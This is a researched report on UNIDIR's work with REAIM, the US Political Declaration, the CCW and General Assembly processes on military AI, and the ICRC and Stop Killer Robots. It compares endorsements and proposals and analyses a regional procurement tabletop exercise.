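# UNIDIR's relations with REAIM, the Political Declaration and other military AI initiatives

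## UNIDIR and the initiatives it works with

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN, based in Geneva. Its staff study weapons, arms control and international security. A growing part of their work concerns AI in the military domain, which covers every military use of artificial intelligence, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Several groups of states and organisations are trying to set rules or standards for these uses. They disagree about whether the rules should be voluntary or binding, and whether they should cover only weapons or all military uses of AI.

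### The institute

At a special session of the UN General Assembly in 1978, the French president proposed an international institute for disarmament research. UNIDIR opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute. In 1982 the Assembly decided that UNIDIR should operate independently under a board of trustees (United Nations, 1991). Its statute followed in December 1984, when the Assembly adopted *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984) by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

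UNIDIR is autonomous in its research but remains tied to the UN. The Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the board, the board reviews the yearly work plan and budget, and the Director reports to the General Assembly. Robin Geiss has held the post since April 2021, according to UNIDIR. In the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), member states described the institute as a "stand-alone, autonomous institution" and repeated that its research should be independent. They also expressed concern that it depends almost wholly on voluntary contributions. The regular UN budget supplied about $786,000 of its $12.7 million total revenue in 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026).

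UNIDIR does research and convenes talks, but it does not negotiate. Authors are responsible for what they write in its publications. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), for example, includes a notice that the views are the author's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. UNIDIR's events bring together people who would not otherwise meet. Its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, in 2025, drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online. Participants at such events express their own views, even when UNIDIR writes the summary.

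States do the negotiating, because only they can commit themselves to the resulting text. UNIDIR's staff may brief delegations or advise the chair of an expert group, and its mandate includes helping all states take an informed part in disarmament efforts. UNIDIR came closer to negotiating in 2025, when it and 24 states jointly submitted a working paper on the UN's women, peace and security agenda to a preparatory meeting for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The negotiators could consider the paper, but the decision remained theirs.

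### The Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots and the CCW talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in 1863, is the oldest of UNIDIR's counterparts. It is a humanitarian organisation that assists victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a conflict may fight. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began campaigning in 2013, seeks new international law on human control over the use of force. Both want a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

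Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They met informally at first, but in 2016 the treaty's parties set up a group of governmental experts, which has led the work since 2017. The group's subject is "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Most states would drop the word "lethal", but China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on keeping it.

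For 2024 to 2026 the parties asked the group to agree, by consensus, on "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying the type of instrument. The group could also consider other measures. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that the main open question is whether the instrument should be legally binding. The group could therefore draft the contents of an agreement, but not negotiate a treaty. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that delegates revise from session to session. The text covers what counts as such a weapon, how humanitarian law applies, what to prohibit or regulate, and who is accountable.

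The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In November 2026 they extended the talks for two more years without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The REAIM summits

REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. "Responsible AI" here means an approach that accepts military AI and sets principles for how armed forces develop, buy and use it. The Netherlands and South Korea co-organised the first summit, held outside the UN in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the conference went back to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summit instead covered military AI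 in general and ended with a non-binding text.

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) acknowledges both the "great opportunities" of AI and risks that states could not yet foresee. It calls for safeguards and human oversight, and for humans to remain responsible and accountable for decisions. It also invites states to write national frameworks and share good practice. Courthouse News counted 25 points in the text and 20 attending states that had not signed it when the conference closed.

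DutchNews put the number of endorsers at 60. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration* (2023), published for the American Society of International Law, gives 57, as does Vestner and François-Blouin's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, written the month after. The lower figure is safer, since two specialist accounts agree on it and 60 may be a rounding. The endorsers included China and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which was not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse.

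South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. Its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action by REAIM (2024), has twenty paragraphs and is much more specific. The Blueprint lists the applications that deserve most attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber and information operations. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training and "appropriate human involvement", and for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also states that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, which suggests what was needed to win the support of military powers. Around 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China, according to a rough count in Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

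Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a postponement from September 2025. UNIDIR ran regional consultations in support of it. The aim was to turn principles into practice, and the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, reads accordingly. In it REAIM invites states and others to:

- carry out risk assessments before deployment and legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons;
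- keep audit trails and set up ways of reporting incidents;
- train operators and commanders before operational use;
- name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- consider crisis-communication arrangements and other voluntary confidence-building measures.

Decision-support systems, in the drafters' words, should "support, not replace" human judgement. The nuclear paragraph from Seoul has no counterpart in the new text.

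Fewer states endorsed it. Dawn, citing Reuters, reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending did so on the day, and more followed. Later that month HCSS, the Hague research centre that runs the secretariat of a Dutch-initiated expert commission on military AI, put the number at more than 40 (HCSS (2026)). Spain's foreign ministry lists 45 states in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States and China are not among them, and Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) confirms that both opted out at the summit. Delegates there blamed some of the hesitation on strained relations between Washington and its European allies. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said instead that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Both explanations could be true, and no public evidence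 shows which mattered more.

### The Political Declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. The declaration shares much of REAIM's vocabulary, but it is a separate initiative with its own list of endorsers.

The Political Declaration has two versions. The first, of 16 February 2023, set out twelve best practices. One was to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and DefenseScoop based its headline, *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, on that provision. By October 2023 the State Department had announced no endorsers. It then issued a revised text, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. The revised text has ten measures and omits the nuclear provision.

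The February and November versions of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) also differ in smaller ways. The February opening requires that the use of AI in armed conflict accord with humanitarian law, while the November opening requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law. In the definition of AI, the last example of what machines might do changed from "taking action" to "generating recommendations". In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the text, and Jenks give allies and partners part of the credit for the Declaration. The changes presumably reflect what those governments would accept, though this is an inference.

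The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, mostly about good management. It says states should have their armed forces adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews, and put senior officials in charge of overseeing high-consequence applications. They should reduce unintended bias, see that personnel take appropriate care, and train users well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. Each system should have a well-defined use and be rigorously tested throughout its life, with methods and data that the state's own defence personnel can audit. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

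These measures apply well beyond weapons. Steene and Jenks mention payroll and the promotion of personnel as military AI capabilities within the Declaration's scope. They also say that it adds no legal obligation and that its auditing measure gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. Endorsing states undertake to implement the measures, make their commitment public and keep talking with one another, but each decides what information about implementation is "appropriate" to release.

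Later in November 2023 the number of endorsers stood at 47, according to Vergun's article for the Defense Department's news service, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They included Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, as the South China Morning Post noted. This count dates from the month of the relaunch and is not a current membership figure. The U.S. State Department (2023) expected continued dialogue, expert exchanges and capacity-building, with regular meetings to begin early in 2024. It is unclear whether the meetings and any working groups have continued since the US administration changed in January 2025. The signs are not encouraging, since the United States, which convened the group, declined to endorse the A Coruña text and has voted against the parallel process at the UN.

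### The General Assembly process

That process is the newest of the efforts. Until late 2024, states at the UN had discussed military AI almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. UNIDIR credits REAIM and the Political Declaration with broadening the discussion, and calls them "incubators for policy action".

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsored both of the resolutions that opened the process. In resolution 79/239, of December 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and risks of AI in the military domain, in areas other than LAWS. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn replies from 73 states earlier that year, which led Bruun and colleagues to suggest that governments have more developed positions on the older topic. In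 the report that followed in June 2025, the Secretary-General recommended steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process".

The Assembly agreed to something more modest in resolution 80/58 of December 2025, which convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states as well as the ICRC, civil society, academia and industry. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's Ministry of Defence, writes in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that several delegations wanted to know what they were agreeing to, someone proposed a series of webinars, and the sponsors settled on "exchanges" because the word was vague enough for most. The only required product was a factual summary. Sixty-six more states, including Spain, co-sponsored the resolution, and it passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Burundi,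 Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

The Assembly also adopts resolutions on autonomous weapons, led by Austria, which are easy to confuse with the two on military AI. In the latest, 80/57, adopted on the same day as 80/58, the Assembly called on the CCW parties to complete their elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The exchanges on military AI have no such aim. Both sets of resolutions pass through the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, where a majority can approve a text over the objections of a major power, which is not possible under the CCW.

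The membership figures in the table below count different acts (ratifying a convention, endorsing a text, voting for a resolution), so they are not directly comparable as measures of support.

| Initiative | Convener | Scope | Legal force | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Independent humanitarian organisation | Humanitarian law, including its application to autonomous weapons | Its positions bind no state; it seeks a treaty | States do not join it |
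| Stop Killer Robots | Coalition of non-governmental organisations | Autonomous weapons | Its positions bind no state; it seeks a treaty | Member organisations |
| CCW talks | Parties to the convention, in Geneva | Lethal autonomous weapon systems | No instrument yet; 2024–26 mandate left its form open | 128 parties, deciding by consensus |
| REAIM | The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain as summit hosts | All military AI | Non-binding | 57 endorsers in 2023, around 60 in 2024, 45 in 2026 |
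| Political Declaration | United States | All military AI | Non-binding | 47 endorsers in November 2023 |
| General Assembly process | UN General Assembly, on a Dutch and South Korean proposal | Military AI other than LAWS | Informal exchanges; no binding outcome | Open to all UN members; 167 voted for resolution 80/58 |

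## The case for voluntary commitments: UNIDIR's work with REAIM and the Political Declaration

REAIM and the Political Declaration both rest on the expectation that governments that will not sign a treaty on military AI may still agree on how to use it responsibly, and then change what their armed forces do. Much of UNIDIR's work on military AI is meant to help governments make that change. It has done most of this work with REAIM and very little with the Declaration.

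### Why start with principles

Principles for all military AI can cover systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out. A decision-support system, for instance, may suggest targets or estimate the risk to civilians while a person still gives the order. It is not an autonomous weapon, but its errors can lead to deaths. The case for voluntary commitments also rests on the assumption that military AI can do good. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* states that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security".

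Another argument for voluntary commitments is speed. UNIDIR researchers Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) observe in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that governments now find new treaties hard to negotiate while the technology keeps spreading. A defence ministry does not have to wait for a treaty, because it already has national strategies, research funding, procurement rules, military doctrine and operating procedures, which the paper calls tools of "tactical governance".

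Procurement is one way voluntary commitments are supposed to take effect. Suppose a ministry adopts the principle that its AI systems should be explainable. The principle changes little on its own, but the ministry can write it into a call for tender, require tests for bias and for resistance to deliberate attack, and refuse to buy a system until it passes. Suppliers then have a commercial reason to comply even if no law requires them to. Persi Paoli and Afina cite as an example the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires rigorous verification, realistic testing and systems that the relevant personnel can audit.

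A treaty would also need such tools. Humanitarian law obliges commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it sets no acceptable error rate for image-recognition software, so someone has to turn the obligation into tests and operating rules. According to HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), states began to write guiding principles because there was no law specific to military AI and they were unsure how to interpret existing law.

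Voluntary initiatives can also include companies. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, point out that a large share of AI research and investment is in the private sector. Companies cannot join a treaty, but they can attend a REAIM summit, and the Seoul Blueprint is addressed to them as well as to states. Defence ministries, which buy and operate the systems, also take part alongside foreign ministries, although many states told UNIDIR in 2025 that the defence sector was still not involved enough.

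Cybersecurity offers a precedent. All UN member states have agreed by consensus on voluntary norms and confidence-building measures for the use of information technology. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) is about what future talks on military AI could learn from them.

Persi Paoli and Afina concede that states' internal rules vary in strength, and that governments harmonise them only as far as this brings a military advantage, for instance within an alliance. A ministry can also drop a test from a contract as quickly as it can add one. Persi Paoli and Afina present these tools as a complement to treaties and arms control, so their argument supports starting with voluntary measures but leaves open whether states should go further.

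### Advice and regional consultations

UNIDIR took up this approach early. In February 2023, the month of the summit in The Hague, UNIDIR (2023) set out a project called Towards Responsible AI in Defence, which aimed to build trust among states and persuade them to adopt practical tools. UNIDIR (2026) also reports that it has advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts of REAIM, beginning well before 2023. It gives no examples, so the effect of this advice on the summits is hard to judge.

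The regional consultations are much better documented. The Netherlands and South Korea convened five in 2024 to prepare for the Seoul summit, and five more with Spain in 2025.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June |
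| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December |

Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and Chile co-hosted the 2024 meetings in their own countries, with Costa Rica as a partner in Santiago. UNIDIR's role that year was to attend and report. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue ran a one-day forecasting exercise before each of the four in-person meetings, using cases such as a state buying surveillance AI from abroad. Governments then discussed their national approaches, the application of humanitarian law and next steps. The Santiago meeting also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because many armed forces in the region have these duties.

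*The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) found six areas of broad agreement, including compliance with international law, the human role in accountability, and the need for training and expertise. It also found five areas of disagreement, the most basic being what the effort should lead to. States also wanted to move from principles to practice.

According to Afina, South Korea then drew on these views for the Blueprint for Action. It is hard to tell how much of the text came from the consultations, because the 2023 Call to Action already covered safeguards and human responsibility.

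UNIDIR had a larger role in 2025, when it facilitated the meetings as "knowledge partner". France, Pakistan and Kenya co-hosted them in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi. States met in plenary and in smaller groups to compare national policies, review the first two summits and suggest priorities for A Coruña. UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise at each meeting, as participants in the 2024 consultations had recommended. After every meeting except the one in Geneva, it led a one-day round table for companies, academics and civil society, which states could also attend. In Geneva these groups joined parts of the main meeting instead.

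African participants reported that many of the continent's military AI strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, and they attributed this to the earlier consultations. The timing is consistent with this, but governments elsewhere were also writing such policies.

UNIDIR researchers also contributed to the Global Commission on REAIM, the expert body that the Dutch government launched at the 2023 summit. GC REAIM (2025) lists Afina and Persi Paoli among its 31 expert advisers, who are separate from the commissioners. In May 2025, Afina and Persi Paoli wrote two policy notes for the Commission, including their paper on tactical governance. The notes express the two researchers' views and do not bind the Commission.

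### The 2025 procurement exercise

The tabletop exercise put general principles under pressure. Participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict who wanted to buy three AI-enabled systems:

- electronic-warfare equipment to disrupt the adversary's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of uncrewed stealth craft that would navigate autonomously and track the adversary's illicit shipments;
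- a decision-support system, added to existing battle-management software, to help commanders with decisions that included the use of force.

They had two months to complete the purchase. UNIDIR chose the short deadline to reflect a worldwide trend towards buying and fielding military AI quickly.

UNIDIR had also drawn up ten measures that a buyer might insist on. The buyer could require regular checks of the system's compliance with international law, regular checks of its performance, and audits by an independent third party. Two more measures would give the buyer complete control over maintenance and decommissioning. The buyer could also ask for all pre-deployment information, such as training data and test methods, and for digital forensics, the technical means to investigate an incident. The last three measures would require the supplier to keep the system reliable throughout its life,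 require it to disclose vulnerabilities discovered after the sale, or give it a "backdoor" for monitoring the system in use.

Some of these conflict, and UNIDIR intended them to. A supplier can hardly guarantee the reliability of a system that it no longer maintains.

Each participant voted for three measures per system, and the groups then discussed the results. Because attendance varied, Afina converted the votes for each measure into a share of all votes cast in that region for that system. If all ten measures had been equally popular, each would have received 10 per cent. The table gives the shares, in per cent, for the measures that mattered most.

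| System | Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Pre-deployment information | 20.7 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Electronic warfare | Consistent reliability | 15.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Electronic warfare | Control of maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
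| Electronic warfare | Legal reviews | 13.3 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Surveillance swarm | Consistent reliability | 22.7 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| Surveillance swarm | Performance reviews | 16.7 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Surveillance swarm | Pre-deployment information | 15.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Surveillance swarm | Legal reviews | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| Decision support | Legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
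| Decision support | Consistent reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Decision support | Pre-deployment information | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Decision support | Digital forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Decision support | Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

The regions agreed most closely on legal reviews for decision support, which received between 16.1 and 18.5 per cent in every region. Participants explained that decision support systems can influence how commanders apply humanitarian law, with direct effects on civilians. Africa, the Asia-Pacific, and West Asia and the Middle East also gave legal reviews more weight for decision support than for either of the other systems. Europe and North America gave them most weight for electronic warfare, and Latin America and the Caribbean for the swarm.

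Reliability came first for the swarm in four of the five regions. Many participants also wanted access to the training data, because a surveillance system trained elsewhere might misread local conditions.

The electronic-warfare results don't fully support Afina's reading that pre-deployment information, reliability and control of maintenance together took a substantial share of the vote in every region. They took 53.3 per cent in Africa but only 23.3 per cent in Europe and North America, less than the 30 per cent that an even spread of votes would have given them. Nobody in Latin America and the Caribbean voted for pre-deployment information.

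Control of maintenance divided the regions in the same way for all three systems. Its share was at least 12 per cent in Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East, and at most 3.3 per cent in Europe and North America. Participants in Islamabad linked their preference to the large share of research done by government agencies in their region and to fears of outside interference. But across the consultations, most participants who wanted a full handover also admitted that they lacked the staff and technology to maintain advanced systems. Independent audits had some support in Europe and North America and almost none in the Asia-Pacific. Audits could supply missing expertise, but participants worried about confidentiality.

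These figures are a weak measure of regional opinion. The Latin American and Caribbean shares for electronic warfare are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which fits 24 votes, or eight people with three votes each. Each vote there was worth about four percentage points. The same arithmetic gives about ten voters in Europe and North America and 45 in Africa. The two regions that depart from the pattern on legal reviews are therefore the two with the fewest voters. The European and North American shares for decision support add up to only 93.4 per cent, so that column probably contains an error as well.

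The figures also don't show what governments want, because state delegations voted alongside people from companies, universities and civil society, and the published shares combine all their votes. The Asia-Pacific group considered a maritime swarm, while the others considered an aerial one. Afina cautions that the results indicate priorities at the meetings, not regional positions, and that a low share does not mean a measure is unimportant.

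The exercise is more useful as a demonstration that a general commitment to reliability or accountability doesn't settle which safeguards to put first when time is short. Participants broadly agreed on responsible AI, but the safeguards they prioritized changed with the system they were buying.

In a second part, which the European and North American group skipped for lack of time, participants reviewed an incident in which the system had worked as intended but had unintended consequences. They also considered a malfunction. They proposed suspending the system at once, investigating both the software and the human decisions, and informing neighbouring states. For decision support, they wanted the commander's screen to show estimates of civilian harm and explain what figures such as a "success rate" meant.

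### Guidelines, RAISE and the industry framework

UNIDIR has also produced tools that states can use between summits. Its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, published in October 2024, explains that most national AI policies left out defence or barely mentioned it when work on the guidelines began. The draft was meant to help governments write, adopt, carry out and review a strategy for AI in security and defence. During the 2025 consultations, states recommended that REAIM acknowledge the guidelines. UNIDIR published the final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, on 19 October 2026, with advice on technical, legal and political questions. Such strategies matter to REAIM because some states gave the lack of a national position as a reason for not endorsing its texts.

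Some of this help also serves the UN process. UNIDIR wrote a briefing note for states preparing the views on military AI that the Secretary-General had requested, as Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) mention in their other note for the Global Commission. UNIDIR also runs an online AI Policy Portal for sharing information and a yearly fellowship in Geneva for women diplomats.

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is UNIDIR's partnership with Microsoft, and South Korea has also supported it. It first met at the Bellagio Center in March 2024 and brings together experts from companies, research and civil society. Participants chose six priorities: a shared knowledge base, trust, the human element, data practices, management over a system's whole life, and destabilisation.

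Afina and Persi Paoli consider universal definitions unattainable, and recall that the CCW expert group struggled with them in its early years. They instead propose that UNIDIR maintain a "living" lexicon of how different states and organisations use words such as "autonomy" and "control". They also recommend identifying "red lines", provided that these rest on evidence and not on exaggerated fears.

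RAISE has members from all the UN's regional groups, including nationals of the five permanent members of the Security Council. At A Coruña, UNIDIR staff met representatives of a Tsinghua University centre that they already work with through RAISE. China did not endorse the summit's text, but RAISE lets UNIDIR keep working with Chinese experts even when their government stays outside an agreement.

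UNIDIR launched its Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain with the UN human rights office at the same summit. It approached companies because, according to its *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026), they make the design choices that shape these systems long before deployment. The framework would give companies a common set of voluntary guidelines and governments a clearer idea of what to expect from a supplier.

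UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is not yet a finished text. On the project page, updated in August, UNIDIR describes a programme of work and invites more contributors. It names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation among those already involved, while others have chosen to remain anonymous. Contributing implies neither endorsement nor any binding commitment. A company can help write the guidelines without promising to follow them, which probably makes companies easier to recruit but leaves their later conduct uncertain.

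### A thinner tie to the Political Declaration

UNIDIR has no documented formal tie to the Political Declaration. No public record shows it advising the United States on the text, facilitating meetings of the endorsing states or reporting on them.

UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) credits REAIM and the Declaration with raising awareness but notes that neither is a universal process. UNIDIR made the same assessment in its formal submission under resolution 79/239. Afina and Persi Paoli also mention the Declaration and the preparations for Seoul as part of the momentum that led RAISE to begin with military uses of AI.

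The Declaration has had its own events, including a side event on the work of its endorsing states, listed on UN Web TV as *Delivering Concrete Solutions*. UNIDIR staff may have attended or spoken at such events, but there is no evidence of a regular role like the one they have in REAIM.

No source directly explains the contrast. One reason may be that REAIM's hosts wanted to hear from every region, including from states that had not endorsed its texts, and a UN institute was well placed to help. The Declaration's follow-up is mainly for states that have already endorsed it. Funding may also play a part, since the Netherlands and South Korea have supported UNIDIR's technology programme and the United States does not appear in its published lists of funders. Neither point is evidence that UNIDIR or Washington turned down closer cooperation, and the United States took part in the 2025 REAIM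 consultation for Europe and North America, which UNIDIR facilitated.

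## The case for binding law: UNIDIR, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots agree that a treaty on autonomous weapons should ban those that target people, but Stop Killer Robots would extend the law much further into other uses of military AI. UNIDIR has studied autonomous weapons since 2013, and its research is relevant to many of their arguments. UNIDIR's ties with the two organisations are much looser than its ties with REAIM.

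### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Navies have long used defensive systems that detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own. As the ICRC explains, an autonomous weapon compares sensor readings, such as heat, shape or speed, with a "target profile", for instance the radar signature of a military vehicle. It applies force when the two match. Whoever activated it may not know exactly what it will hit. That matters more in a town than at sea, where the surroundings are controlled and the targets are clearly military.

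The ICRC (2022) has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits to autonomous weapons, and since 2021 it has called for legally binding rules. Its proposed rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain what it will do. Humanitarian law requires attackers to aim at a specific military objective and limit the attack's effects, which they cannot do if they cannot foresee those effects. The examples in the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* include weapons that rely on opaque machine learning, weapons whose behaviour may change after an attack begins, and complex swarms. The ICRC considers such weapons indiscriminate by nature and therefore already prohibited by existing law, but it wants a treaty to make the prohibition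 explicit. The ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks.

The ban on weapons that target people would go beyond existing law. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on context and can change quickly, for instance when a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It concedes that lawful use may be possible in theory, but notes that the same was true of anti-personnel landmines, whose users overwhelmingly failed to comply with the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and terrorists would acquire these weapons.

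Better sensors could weaken that part of the argument, but they would not resolve the ICRC's ethical objection that such weapons reduce people to data points and in effect leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes restrictions:

- they may attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars;
- they may operate only for a limited time and in a limited area;
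- they may carry out only a limited number of attacks;
- nobody may use them where civilians or civilian objects are present;
- a person must, as far as feasible, be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off, and a weapon that nobody can switch off must destroy or disable itself when it has served its purpose.

The words "by nature" exclude objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

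By August 2026, the CCW expert group's draft included neither the ban on targeting people nor the "by nature" restriction, which had still appeared in the chair's text of December 2025. The ICRC proposed wording for both in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), partly so that the text would do more than restate humanitarian law. It nonetheless called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations.

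The ICRC asks for much the same things on decision support as REAIM does. Its 16 preliminary recommendations include testing, legal reviews, reliable data and training against automation bias. It accepts that a well-designed system may help protect civilians, for example by gathering information about where they are or suggesting a weapon that would harm fewer of them. But it says a person must decide whether an attack is lawful.

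This is difficult to guarantee. The ICRC warns that a commander under pressure may become a "human rubber stamp". Training data can lose their value once fighting starts, because the enemy changes its behaviour, and an error in one system can spread to others that use its output. Good software cannot make an unlawful targeting policy lawful, and may only apply it faster and on a larger scale. The ICRC would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. For military AI in general, it accepts that further measures could be law, operational guidance or policy, depending on the use.

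### The joint appeals

The ICRC has twice joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for a treaty. In October 2023, António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on world leaders to start negotiations and conclude them by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*.

Negotiations had not begun when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously. They wanted negotiations to begin at once and described the CCW Review Conference in November as the clearest path, but this time they set no deadline for finishing the negotiations.

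Reports of the appeal differ on whether anyone has used such weapons. Keaten (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed their use on the battlefield. In UN Geneva's more precise summary of the press briefing (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target people. He added that ships had long carried autonomous defences, which had caused casualties among combatants. Stop Killer Robots stated the same month that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. Both statements can be true, since Gisel was speaking only of confirmed attacks on people.

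### What Stop Killer Robots wants

Stop Killer Robots had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025. Its steering committee includes Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Privacy International, according to its *About Us* page. The coalition wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

Stop Killer Robots' central demand is "meaningful human control" over any use of force, so that a person is responsible and can be held to account. A person's formal approval would not be enough to meet this demand. The campaign's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* cites reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used decision-support systems to suggest human targets and approved them in large numbers, at high speed and with minimal scrutiny. The campaign regards such strikes as close to those of an autonomous weapon. A decision-support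 system could also become an autonomous weapon if someone connected it to an armed platform. The submission does not specify how much time or information a person would need for control to be meaningful, so negotiators would have to settle this.

The campaign objects to machines that target people because it considers this digital dehumanisation, its term for reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. It argues that AI systems inevitably reproduce racism, sexism and other biases, so people who are already marginalised would suffer most. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told delegates in New York that autonomy in weapons would affect law enforcement and border control as well as war.

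The ICRC shares some of these ethical concerns, but it relies more on humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots worries that the CCW talks now focus so much on legal compliance that states may play down the broader importance of human control. It is also more sceptical of military AI in general. In 2025 it widened its work to include decision-support and AI-enabled targeting systems, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It wants states to consider further legal instruments for these systems and to weigh the risks "whatever the perceived 'benefits' may be".

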